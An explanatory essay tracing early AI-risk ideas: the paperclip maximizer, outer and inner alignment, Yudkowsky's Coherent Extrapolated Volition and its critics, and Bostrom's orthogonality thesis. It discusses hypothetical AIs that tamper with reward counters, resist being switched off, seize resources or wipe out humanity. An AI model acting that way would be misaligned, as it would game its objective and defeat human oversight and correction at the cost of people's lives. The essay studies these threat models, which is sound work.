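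In 2003 Bostrom claimed, with hardly any argument, that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal. AIXI supports this claim because it precisely describes extremely capable planning while leaving the goal unspecified. But AIXI is only one design, and others may not separate planning and goals so neatly. In February 2004 Yudkowsky mentioned reinforcement on neural networks as a method that "doesn't cleanly separate" a machine's picture of the world from its calculation of value. What such a machine learns about the world might therefore also change its goals.

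If AIXI's reward were connected to a paperclip counter, it would make paperclips for the reward, and would tamper with the counter if that were easier. So it is not quite a paperclip maximiser either. Yudkowsky's Alignment Forum entry *Paperclip maximizer* defined a machine whose goal is the paperclips themselves. Each paperclip counts in proportion to how many seconds it lasts, so ten that last a minute are worth as much as one that lasts ten minutes. This quantity could replace the rewards in Hutter's formula, but the machine would then have to recognise a paperclip inside every program it considered, however strange the world that program described, and the formula includes no method for this.

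On the podcast, Yudkowsky compared the two motives by imagining a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for each paperclip. People would work out how to make a great many, and they would keep growing food and doing research so that they could make more. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use all the same methods. Paperclips would be a subgoal for people and the supergoal for the machine, but this difference doesn't affect how well either could plan.

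### The wrong goal, or no control over the goal

Bostrom's paper describes a machine turning the Earth into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". That phrase may have helped to suggest a cruder story that readers often remember but Bostrom did not write, in which the owner of a paperclip factory tells an AI to make paperclips and it takes over the universe. His later explanation was closer to the factory story than his paper was. He told an interviewer that the paperclip machine stood for a wider category of failures that begin when people ask a system to do one thing.

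Yudkowsky objected to the factory story on the podcast. He expected the first machine with general intelligence to come from a laboratory devoted to building one, just as the first aeroplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap. He also thought the people there would not be "dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. In the transcript from MIRI, he said the original scenario involved a machine with a "randomly rolled utility function", meaning an effectively random rule for scoring outcomes. The highest-scoring outcome happens to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip.

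The shapes are tiny because the machine is maximizing their number from a limited amount of matter. If its rule counts shapes and ignores size, an ordinary one-gram paperclip scores one point, and so does a paperclip-shaped molecule of a thousand carbon atoms. A gram of carbon is enough for about 5 × 10^19 such molecules, so the machine would have no reason to make paperclips that can hold paper together.

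Researchers now call these two problems outer and inner alignment failure. In an outer failure, people give the machine the wrong goal. In an inner failure, they try to give it one goal, but the process that builds the machine leaves it with another. Better instructions can prevent only outer failures. Yudkowsky told Harris that the technical difficulty was getting an AI to have a particular set of goals, keep them, and carry them out in the real world.

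Bostrom's text is compatible with both meanings. A "big mistake" in designing a goal system could be choosing a bad goal, or building the system so badly that it ends up with a goal nobody chose. The usual contrast between the two men therefore depends on reading his sentence more narrowly than its wording requires.

Both versions are also replies to the hope that a machine wiser than people would create something worthwhile. Yudkowsky recalled that he first used the example against someone who had asked what right people had to constrain things smarter than themselves. He told Harris that he had a great deal of sympathy with this sentiment, which is close to what he believed in the 1990s. He chose paperclips as an example of something worthless even to a person with very broad sympathies, who accepts that a superior mind may value things people don't yet understand. He said that a paperclip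 still seems pretty pointless however long one looks at it.

### What Yudkowsky wrote at the time

The message of 11 March 2003 fits part of this account. As Yudkowsky remembered in 2018, he was evidently replying to someone who had a higher opinion of superintelligent machines than he did. But the sentence about paperclips doesn't mention molecules or explain how the machine got its goal. His other example, AIXI-tl, fits less well because nobody loses control of its goal. Hutter designed it to pursue reward, and the danger comes from what pursuing reward would lead it to do.

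The exchange with Goertzel is better evidence. In it, Yudkowsky argued that a moral AI must contain some critical piece of information too long to arise by chance, so its builders would have to transfer it from existing humans or repeat the conditions of human evolution with impossible precision. For example, a random process has about one chance in 10^30 of producing a particular 100-bit string. On this view, a machine whose builders don't know how to supply the information will almost certainly end up with some other goal, which is what "randomly rolled" suggests. Yudkowsky admitted that he was relying on a theory he had not published, and Goertzel was not convinced.

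The tiny shapes also appear in Yudkowsky's May 2003 objection to Hibbard, as mannequins rather than paperclips. They come very close to the picture he later described. The goal here is a bad generalisation from examples that people chose, so it is not random, but nobody intended it.

The SL4 message of February 2004 suggests the opposite. Yudkowsky was arguing with another subscriber, Keith Henson, about whether copies of an AI in distant places would come into conflict as they learned different things. He thought that copies whose goal was to turn everything into paperclips need not conflict, because learning would make them better at pursuing that goal without changing it. Henson replied that such a machine might think about what paperclips are for. It might then switch from metal to plastic, try report covers, which do the job better, and finally give up on fastening paper and make magnetic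 media.

Yudkowsky answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Holding papers together is a human purpose that the machine doesn't share. He added that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process". He treats the goal as the builder's choice, much as in the factory story he later complained about. But he was making a point about stability, so he didn't need to explain where the goal came from.

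By December 2004, Yudkowsky was using paperclips as an example of what happens when nobody has chosen an AI's goal properly. Justin Corwin, another subscriber, had written an essay about the economic value of AI and wanted to tell investors what it was likely to do for people. Yudkowsky interrupted Corwin's sentence about this with "Turn the solar system into paperclips", and added that doing something "for us" would take a little more work. He expected a result like the paperclips from any self-improving AI that somebody "hacks together" without solving the problem of Friendliness. He said he would avoid this by using only algorithms he understood and by not letting an AI make changes to itself that were merely likely to be right.

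By 2004 Yudkowsky had certainly been worried for at least a year about goals that nobody had chosen. He didn't use "paperclips" with one fixed meaning at the time, and the surviving messages don't contain the full scenario he described in 2018, which combined a random goal with paperclip-shaped molecules. He may have written it in the message he could not find, or he may have combined several arguments from those years in his memory, just as he later simplified the dates of his own change of mind.

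### Why some people now say "squiggles"

Editors at LessWrong renamed their entry to discourage the factory story. The April 2023 version, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, describes a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles. Nobody would order an AI to make squiggles, so the new name makes it harder to imagine that the machine is following instructions. According to a historical note in the entry, people originally chose paperclips for a similar reason, since no one was likely to build a paperclip maximizer and paperclips carried none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning wars.

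At first the note stated as fact that the example was originally about inner failure. A LessWrong editor later changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it, which is as much as the evidence supports. One user objected to the renaming, arguing that the paperclip maximiser is a separate idea with its own lesson, whatever Yudkowsky first intended, and that the editors were removing it from the record. The objection is fair, since by August 2003 Bostrom's paper had described a machine that makes actual paperclips. The renamed entry still quotes Bostrom's line about paperclip manufacturing facilities.

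## Coherent Extrapolated Volition (2004): choosing goals that intelligence will not supply

If a superintelligence can pursue paperclips as competently as any other goal, somebody has to decide what it should pursue. Yudkowsky gave his answer in spring 2004, in an essay he first called "Collective Volition". In *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the whole human species agreed and would go ahead.

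In an essay he later titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The machine would act only where those wishes agreed.

He divided Friendly AI into three problems. One was to keep a goal stable while the machine rewrites itself, which he thought relatively straightforward in theory. Another was to choose something good for the machine to do. The hardest was to specify any lasting goal that would not lead the machine to wipe out humanity. An AI designed to seek presses of a reward button, for instance, might fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers recording its reward. The paper also describes an AI that is trained to make people smile and produces tiny smiley faces, an example he used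 again in his 2006 book chapter.

The essay covers only the choice of what the machine should do. Yudkowsky compared this to explaining toast, which is much easier than explaining a toaster. He warned that until someone solved the technical problems, a designer's good intentions would make no difference.

### From a moral mind to an optimization process

In the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote about creating a "transhuman mind" whose actions might be "benevolent or malevolent". The Singularity Institute still used this kind of language on 18 May 2004, when its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson 2004), printed an interview in which he hoped that a Friendly AI could improve to the level of a moral philosopher or Martin Luther King, or beyond. The interview may be older than the bulletin. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he apologised for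 still writing "Artificial Intelligence" and said that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

He explained in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that an optimization process is anything that narrows the future to a small set of possible outcomes. Human intelligence does this by planning, and natural selection does it without foresight. He found a third example in a science-fiction story he was writing, in which a physical effect guarantees a certain outcome and therefore whatever must happen before it. When he saw what the three had in common, he looked back at his earlier work and thought, "I've been a fool." He couldn't date this realization exactly, but he placed it after a paper he wrote in 2002, and he was using the term "optimization process" on SL4 by February 2004.

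On this view, as in Hutter's AIXI, the rule that scores outcomes is separate from the machine's skill at planning. Yudkowsky thought words like "mind" and "goal" made this hard to see, because they lead people to imagine an agent that might be wise enough to choose between goals, or might realise that its goals are not what its programmers meant.

In 2001 he had recommended Friendly AI partly as a precaution. By his later account, he was not yet sure whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. Now he was sure that it could. He also concluded that his 1990s design would have wiped out humanity and filled its part of the universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. A machine looking for an unknown goal would be expected to make such tools, because they are useful whatever the goal turns out to be.

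The new vocabulary also changed Yudkowsky's view of prediction. As a teenager, he had insisted that nobody could comprehend a superintelligence. In December 2004, he told SL4 that he used to say this "when intelligence was a sacred mystery to me". He would now start a Friendly AI only if he could make a strong prediction, even an abstract one, about its effects.

In a comment on the 2008 post, a reader called Roko objected that some minds, including his own, don't work like this, and that he had seen no evidence that minds become such optimizers by modifying themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that human beings don't fit the model. This complicates the 2004 proposal, because the machine has to take its direction from human beings.

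### Fred and the two boxes

In the essay's main example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. A helper who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky called Fred's choice of box A his "decision" and used "volition" for the choice Fred would make if he knew the truth. To extrapolate Fred's volition, one takes a model of Fred, adds the missing fact, and sees which box the altered Fred chooses.

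Cases where a person only lacks facts are easier than cases like the following one. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but a look inside Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve and has made up the rest. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Modeled with less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concluded that the killing is not part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided on it.

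Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person. Fred would agree about the box as soon as someone told him, so the distance is short. Steve's case is at medium distance, where a person might need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, the present person would find the wish incomprehensible.

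Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could say what a Friendly AI's code should look like, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Yet he already has wishes relevant to the question. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips.

Yudkowsky did not want people to treat their friends this way, because he thought they were too bad at extrapolation and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that. But in Yudkowsky's view, a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would be little better than a murderer.

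### From one person to humanity

The machine would extrapolate everyone's volition, including how people would influence each other, since nobody grows up "alone in a padded cell". Yudkowsky introduced two measures of what could go wrong. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best forecast is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't.

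Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes have little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but invented numbers can illustrate this. If each person in the majority counts for 0.1 because the preference is weak, and each person in the minority counts for 0.9, then for every hundred people the majority has 6 points and the minority has 9.

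Yudkowsky wanted the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, he thought a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

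A machine could misuse even a correct account of what people want. On 12 June 2004, Yudkowsky explained on SL4 that a machine whose fixed goal was to satisfy people's goals could alter people to make their goals easier to satisfy. Hibbard later found the same fault in his own proposal to reward machines for human happiness. Yudkowsky's machine would instead treat its decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide. If people would decide against being altered, the machine would have no separate goal that would give it a reason to alter them. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not yet know how to define this formally.

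### A starting point that can replace itself

Yudkowsky meant the extrapolation as an "initial dynamic", the procedure the machine would start with and use mainly to determine what should come next. Humanity's extrapolated volition might favor a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, or no AI at all. He therefore thought the programmers did not have to get the procedure exactly right, as long as it worked well enough to produce its replacement.

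This led him to revise the essay two days after writing it. He decided that he had confused a starting procedure with what he called a "Nice Place to Live", and that the rules about how much agreement the machine needs before it acts belonged to the second. If the starting procedure required compromise, people would have to compromise even about whether to abandon compromise, and the programmers' first attempt would be very hard to improve. He left the original rules in the text with a note that they might not survive, and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

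Yudkowsky withdrew certain rules from the proposal but kept its central idea. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* therefore goes too far when it reports that he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately.

He also warned that the essay's definitions of spread, muddle and distance were makeshift, and that it did not explain how to build anything. He worried that an accurate model of a person might itself be a person, and that a ban on such models might bias the results. "Ask me again about this problem in a year," he wrote. According to a summary of his later post *Nonsentient Optimizers* (2008), he was still concerned about this and thought the ethics might be simpler if the AI itself was not a person either.

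Yudkowsky feared that people would enjoy debating what humanity would want and do nothing else, so he asked SL4 subscribers who wanted to speculate about it to donate to the Singularity Institute. A donation of $10 allowed 48 hours of speculation, $200 allowed a year, and $1,000 lasted until the Singularity, but subscribers could point out problems for free.

### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky argued against giving AIs a short list of moral principles, as many people had proposed. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, he wrote, so even a perfect copy of ten would leave out the rest. A machine might then keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. He also asked what would happen if the programmers chose the wrong principles. Nick Tarleton (2010), in a paper also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, likewise presented the scheme as an alternative to programming in one moral theory.

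To find a method that did not favour the programmers, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda members building the first superintelligence. They are competent and sincerely fear ruining the future. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in their position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. The advice has to be something that each side would want the other to follow. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself. They would also tell him to include everyone in the extrapolation, because he would never agree to include only Muslims.

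Builders have reason to accept the argument only if they think they may be badly wrong. Yudkowsky had little to offer against builders without such doubts except the hope that they would fail.

Samantha Atkins asked whether the best vision might belong to a few unusually wise people. Yudkowsky answered that if most people would come to share that vision as they grew wiser, the extrapolation should find it anyway. To pick out the wise in advance, the machine would need a standard of wisdom, which it could get only from human judgement. Programmers who supplied their own standard would be "taking over the world by proxy".

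Christian Rovner, a volunteer at the Institute, worried that a majority could override people's rights. In one case the essay describes, 80% of extrapolated humanity turns out to be selfish and might exclude the other 20% from the process, or let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but still refused to include a bill of rights. He argued that a machine can learn about rights only from people who believe in them, and that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that the successor that humanity chose would include a bill of rights.

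He applied the same rule to his own preferences. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagined a good superintelligence setting up better rules for the world and then fading into the background, but he believed he was not allowed to program this in.

Yudkowsky's safeguard was a possible Last Judge, someone who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Programmers could switch the machine off but not steer it. If the first procedure produced a terrible result, they might try another, up to about three in total. Three options give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. The safeguard is weaker than it sounds because, as Yudkowsky noted, many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by some of its moral progress. A judge might therefore reject a good future, and could also approve a bad one.

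Some critics preferred to serve each person's extrapolated wishes separately. Yudkowsky objected that a collective procedure could turn itself into an individual one, but an individual procedure could not become collective, because no one person's wishes could change the rules for everybody. He added that a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to grow into a human adult, so a machine that served only that mind might turn the infant into something else.

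In November 2005 Russell Wallace asked on SL4 for an escape clause that would let people leave the common path. Michael Wilson (2005), in *Re: Extrapolated volition*, replied that humanity's extrapolated volition would add the clause if it was a good idea. That reply won't satisfy someone who wants the clause in case the extrapolation goes wrong. Wilson himself thought Yudkowsky was too attached to finding a single perfect solution. He would rather humanity reached the future with a few problems than died waiting.

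### Whether the wishes would agree

Yudkowsky expected agreement for several reasons. Some disputes rest on mistakes of fact, which better knowledge would remove. Others rest on poor reasoning, or on impulses that people would rather not have. As in 2001, he also expected goodwill to add up. In his new example, Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other like the light waves in a laser. Two people are a small sample, though, and goodwill towards everyone does not settle what to do for them.

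Goertzel (2005), in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, described how agreement might fail. Perhaps minds that grow much wiser settle into one of a few very different final states, and which one a person reaches depends heavily on circumstances. Suppose that, averaged over plausible circumstances, 40% of people end up in state A, 35% in B and 25% in C. Goertzel was not at all comfortable with letting the most common state decide the future. He also did not think that a Last Judge who could only answer yes or no could deal with this result.

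He suggested that people study the machine's first extrapolation, then run a second on humanity as changed by that study, and continue until successive results roughly agreed. This keeps living people involved, but the results could also converge because repeated study led people to accept them. In 2004 Yudkowsky had already opposed showing people the machine's reasoning, because he wanted them to work out their own philosophies. Otherwise they might one day turn to their volition for guidance and learn that they had no other method left.

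Yudkowsky proposed leaving options open where people's wishes diverge. If almost nothing cohered, he would accept that humanity doesn't want anything in the required sense. He allowed a limited search for another reasonable definition of "want" that did produce agreement, but said the machine must never force an answer. Goertzel offered his scheme mainly for amusement, since he expected accurate extrapolation to be far harder than building superhuman AI.

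### Hibbard's critique

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (December 2005), Hibbard called the essay an improvement on the Institute's earlier guidelines because it no longer relied on undefined words like "good" and "mistaken". He then attacked it on several grounds. Yudkowsky is not known to have replied directly, but the essay already answers some of the objections.

Hibbard's most damaging objection concerned what happens if the extrapolation fails. He expected it to fail because any prediction covers many possible futures, and one collective volition may not fit them all. A failed machine would shut down safely, but other groups would go on building theirs. Yudkowsky had written that switching it off would leave humanity no worse off than before, which is true, but by his own account humanity was already in great danger.

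Hibbard also doubted that the Institute could beat Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense to the first true AI. If it did, he thought the government would take over the project, as it had suppressed a professor's work on encryption in the 1970s. Yudkowsky had advised people not to argue about politics, because careless researchers and terrorists would both destroy the world if they lacked the technical skill. His reasoning shows why good intentions are not enough, but it doesn't include a plan for dealing with careless researchers.

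Hibbard also repeated his 2003 question about which values would guide the machine while it was still learning. The essay has no answer except that programmers could tinker with the procedure for years.

Hibbard's other objections were weaker. He pointed out that Yudkowsky mocked machines that respond to smiles but also wrote that the rules would change "if we scream", and he asked how Yudkowsky's machine could recognise emotions reliably if the others could not. But the screams stand for people's considered objections, which the machine would predict from a model of their minds. Hibbard also thought the scheme assumed a final state of history, whereas Yudkowsky intended it to give humanity time to grow up.

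Finally, Hibbard argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem threatened the Institute's plan to prove that a machine's goal would survive its self-modification. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, but it does not show that the statement about the machine's goal would be one of them.

### What the programmers still decide

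Wilson sorted designs for Friendly AI by how much the builders specify. In the 2001 design, the builders supply ground rules and higher-level goals for revising those rules. In the 2004 design, they specify as little as possible, and the machine must get its goals from human minds before it affects the world. This process would reveal any moral truth that would persuade every open-minded human.

The builders define the question that the machine tries to answer. They decide that it should consult living humans rather than chimpanzees, what counts as knowing more or thinking faster, and how to combine the results. Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He also thought different reasonable starting procedures might settle on different final ones, each best by its own standard. Wilson expected the outcome to depend on the starting point more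 than Yudkowsky might like.

The design therefore fixes the goal but still allows it to change. The machine may replace the whole procedure, but only if the procedure its builders gave it leads it to do so. Calling a procedure a method for extrapolating volition does not make it one. Yudkowsky gave the example of a machine that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving leaves. A machine built that way would ignore Fred's objections because it would consult only the leaves.

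## How the early texts agree and differ, and what the 2012 thesis kept

The view that a superintelligence's design determines its goals combines four claims, and hardly any of the early writers accepted all of them without conditions:

- Possibility: a highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal.
- Origin: its starting goals come from the people who build it, including their mistakes.
- Persistence: it will keep those goals.
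- Danger: unless its builders take care, the goals will be harmful.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a machine could pick up an arbitrary goal by chance. It could start with its builders' goals and then lose them, which Goertzel thought likely. It could also keep a harmless goal forever.

In the table, a text "assumes" a claim if it relies on the claim without stating it, and "qualifies" a claim if it accepts it only partly or under some condition.

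| Text | Possibility | Origin | Persistence | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *Singularity Analysis*, 1998 | Denies: arbitrary goals fade as a machine rewrites itself | Qualifies: builders can add goals but should not | Denies, except for rational goals | Denies: the mistake is to add goals at all |
| Hall, *Ethics for Machines*, 2000 | Qualifies: competition favours moral machines in the long run | Qualifies: true of the first machines | Qualifies: machines keep an ethics that is useful to them | Asserts for the first machines |
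| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | Qualifies: unless there is an objective morality | Qualifies: the machine should outgrow its builders' errors | Qualifies: builders should prevent it for mistaken goals | Qualifies: small accidents should give warning |
| Bostrom, *Existential Risks*, 2002 | Assumes | Qualifies: goals can also come from a copied human mind or from competition | Assumes | Qualifies: a serious risk, with no probability |
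| Goertzel, two pieces of 2002 | Qualifies: friendliness to humans is too concrete to stay on top | Qualifies: upbringing and company matter too | Denies | Assumes, and doubts that care is enough |
| Bostrom, *Ethical Issues*, 2003 | Asserts | Asserts | Qualifies: for machines with a definite top goal | Qualifies: a big mistake could be fatal |
| Yudkowsky, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, 2004 | Assumes | Qualifies: builders set the question and human wishes supply the answer | Qualifies: builders have to achieve it | Asserts |
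| Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will*, 2012 | Asserts, with small exceptions | Qualifies: if the designers succeed | Qualifies: a tendency with four exceptions | Qualifies: in many situations |

Only the 2003 paper asserts both possibility and origin without conditions. *Creating Friendly AI* qualifies the claim about origin, even though much of it is about what builders must put into a machine. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to eventually depend on its builders as little as possible, and when he announced the draft in April 2001, he listed "programmer-independence" among its topics. The book describes a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. He imagined that if a later researcher wrote a book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a better design and an utterly different philosophy behind it, the perfect machine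 would redesign itself to match.

He offered this as an ideal, before considering any compromises. A real machine could approach it only if its builders had given it a good way of recognising a better philosophy. The claim about where a machine's goals come from would then still hold for that part of the design, on which everything else depended.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom gave much the same argument that a superintelligence would keep its goals, but Bostrom relied on it more. He thought a definite top goal was enough, whereas Yudkowsky in 2004 still counted goal stability among the unsolved technical problems.

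The early texts differ most about danger. Bostrom described what could go wrong but did not say how likely it was. In 2001 Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about the story of a machine that destroys the solar system to solve the Riemann hypothesis. He said the story alarms people only because everyone, including the sceptic who tells it, knows that this behaviour is unfriendly. He thought that if builders could make a machine that fully understood the judgement behind that reaction, they might not have to compromise on the design. By 2004 he thought it hard to specify any lasting goal that would not lead a machine to wipe out humanity.

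### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom named the possibility claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could exist alongside "more or less any final goal", or supergoal. The name treats intelligence and goals as axes at right angles on a graph, where one can move along either axis without moving along the other.

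Bostrom began, as in 2003, with a warning against anthropomorphism. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had vastly different minds, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An AI could differ from humans far more. It might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

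The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also counts as a machine's own only if it is connected to the machine's decisions, and making that connection takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. An intelligent machine that can modify itself and whose urgent goal is to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Only this last exception affects superintelligences, and it gives no reason to expect them to be good.

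In a note, Bostrom added that the thesis is about what is logically possible. It does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal, even for someone who knew how to build one.

The thesis uses "intelligence" in the narrow sense of skill at planning and prediction. To distinguish this from rationality, Bostrom used an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain normally unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, and Bostrom did not need to disagree, because the man could still plan with great skill. Bostrom chose the narrow sense because a machine that plans extremely well can have an enormous effect on the world, whether or not philosophers would call it fully rational.

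### Why the thesis does not need Hume

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that a house is on fire makes people run only if they also want to avoid being burnt. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could believe every moral truth and still not act on any of them if it lacked a suitable desire. This would answer the objection that great intelligence leads to moral beliefs, which then lead to moral motives.

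Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom gave three ways in which the thesis could survive without it:

- Some beliefs may motivate by themselves, but a strong enough desire could override them.
- A machine could become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- A machine could be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and its builders could still make it pursue any goal.

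He made a similar point about objective moral facts. Even if these facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them.

These replies are enough for a thesis about possibility, which needs only one possible machine of the right kind, but they are weaker as predictions. The suggestion that a machine might never acquire the motivating beliefs also seems to conflict with the 2003 paper, in which Bostrom expected a superintelligence to surpass people in moral thinking if ethics has correct answers. The two are consistent only because "could" in the 2012 thesis covers machines that nobody would expect to be typical.

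### What the thesis added and what it dropped

Häggström credited Bostrom with first formalising the thesis, but found a less explicit form of it in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI risk. The idea goes back at least to Bostrom's 2003 paper. The 2012 paper added a precise statement, a list of exceptions and a defence that doesn't depend on settling what morality is. Stuart Armstrong later defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, partly by pointing to AIXI, a mathematical design, and partly by arguing that such agents are physically possible. Yudkowsky had cited a smaller version of AIXI in 2003.

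Bostrom also paired the thesis with a separate one about convergent subgoals, which provides most of the explanation for why strange goals would be dangerous. One of his footnotes goes further than Yudkowsky had in 2001 by arguing that even a modest goal may be unsafe. A machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could count them repeatedly after making them, with each check adding slightly less certainty than the one before. If it has nothing better to do, it may keep acquiring resources for more checks indefinitely.

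The thesis leaves out the claim about builders and is equally true of a machine whose goals come from programmers, evolution or a stray particle. Builders appear later in the paper, where Bostrom listed ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers can make it stably pursue the goal they choose, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. If it is made by copying a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. If nobody knows its goals, convergent subgoals still allow some predictions.

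The 2012 thesis is more general than the texts of 2001 to 2004, and less useful to someone who wants to build a machine. In 2003 Bostrom told designers that a superintelligence's original motivations were up to them, and he recommended friendliness as an explicit top goal. The 2012 paper omits this advice and his conclusion that people should build a superintelligence carefully and as soon as possible.

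Bostrom thought that a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi was "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. He gave hardly any argument for this, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it, since two things can both be possible while one is much more likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of defending the modest claim about possibility and then relying on a much stronger one about likelihood. Bostrom kept the two claims apart in his note, but a reader who remembers only the thesis could easily assume that it supports the stronger claim too.

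### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

The best philosophical objection takes advantage of the narrow definition. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the usual case for danger as an argument with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

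The two premises are supposed to imply that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon accept both, but they think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. In their view, a machine would escape human control if it had general intelligence, the kind humans have, to a much greater degree. Goals can vary freely only with instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

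Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. People who fear such machines expect it to work out that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and that it might win more often if it killed everyone. To have these thoughts, it must consider the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would then fail to notice that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think any line between the thoughts it can have and those it can't is arbitrary.

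They also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow orders, whereas the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The example works better against them, because the general still wants to win the war. She has revised a subgoal to serve her supergoal, which instrumental intelligence covers. The example would support their case if thinking about the war had led her to stop wanting victory.

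People sometimes change their minds in that deeper way, as Müller and Cannon rightly say. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. But people usually have many goals and can judge one by the others. In another of Müller and Cannon's examples, an adult lets a child win at chess, which makes sense because the adult cares about the child as well as the game. A machine that cares only about Go has no other goal by which to judge that one.

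Müller and Cannon asked what would stop a superintelligence from reflecting on its goals and changing them. Häggström answered that it would certainly be able to reflect on its supergoals, and that how often it did so might depend on its design. Like Bostrom, he expected it to change them rarely, and mainly under pressure from other agents. Because this reasoning serves a goal, he thought instrumental intelligence was enough for both premises and saw no need for a second kind. He compared the machine's determination to that of a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. He thought humans may be more flexible about their goals because they are confused about what they want, rather than because they are more intelligent.

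His reply fails if three disputed philosophical views are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them acts on them. Häggström called this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. It spells out the premises of the old inference from intelligence to benevolence. He conceded that one of his arguments was slightly circular, because it assumed a machine could have a stable supergoal such as making paperclips, which the three views together would rule out.

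He doubted the combination but did not think anyone could dismiss it, so he treated it as lowering the risk. Suppose someone gives it a 20% chance of being true and thinks a catastrophe is 30% likely if it is false. If acting on moral truth would be good for people, the overall risk is 80% of 30%, or 24%. But acting on it might be bad for them. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered that morality might require as much pleasure as possible, in which case a perfectly moral machine might convert everyone into matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

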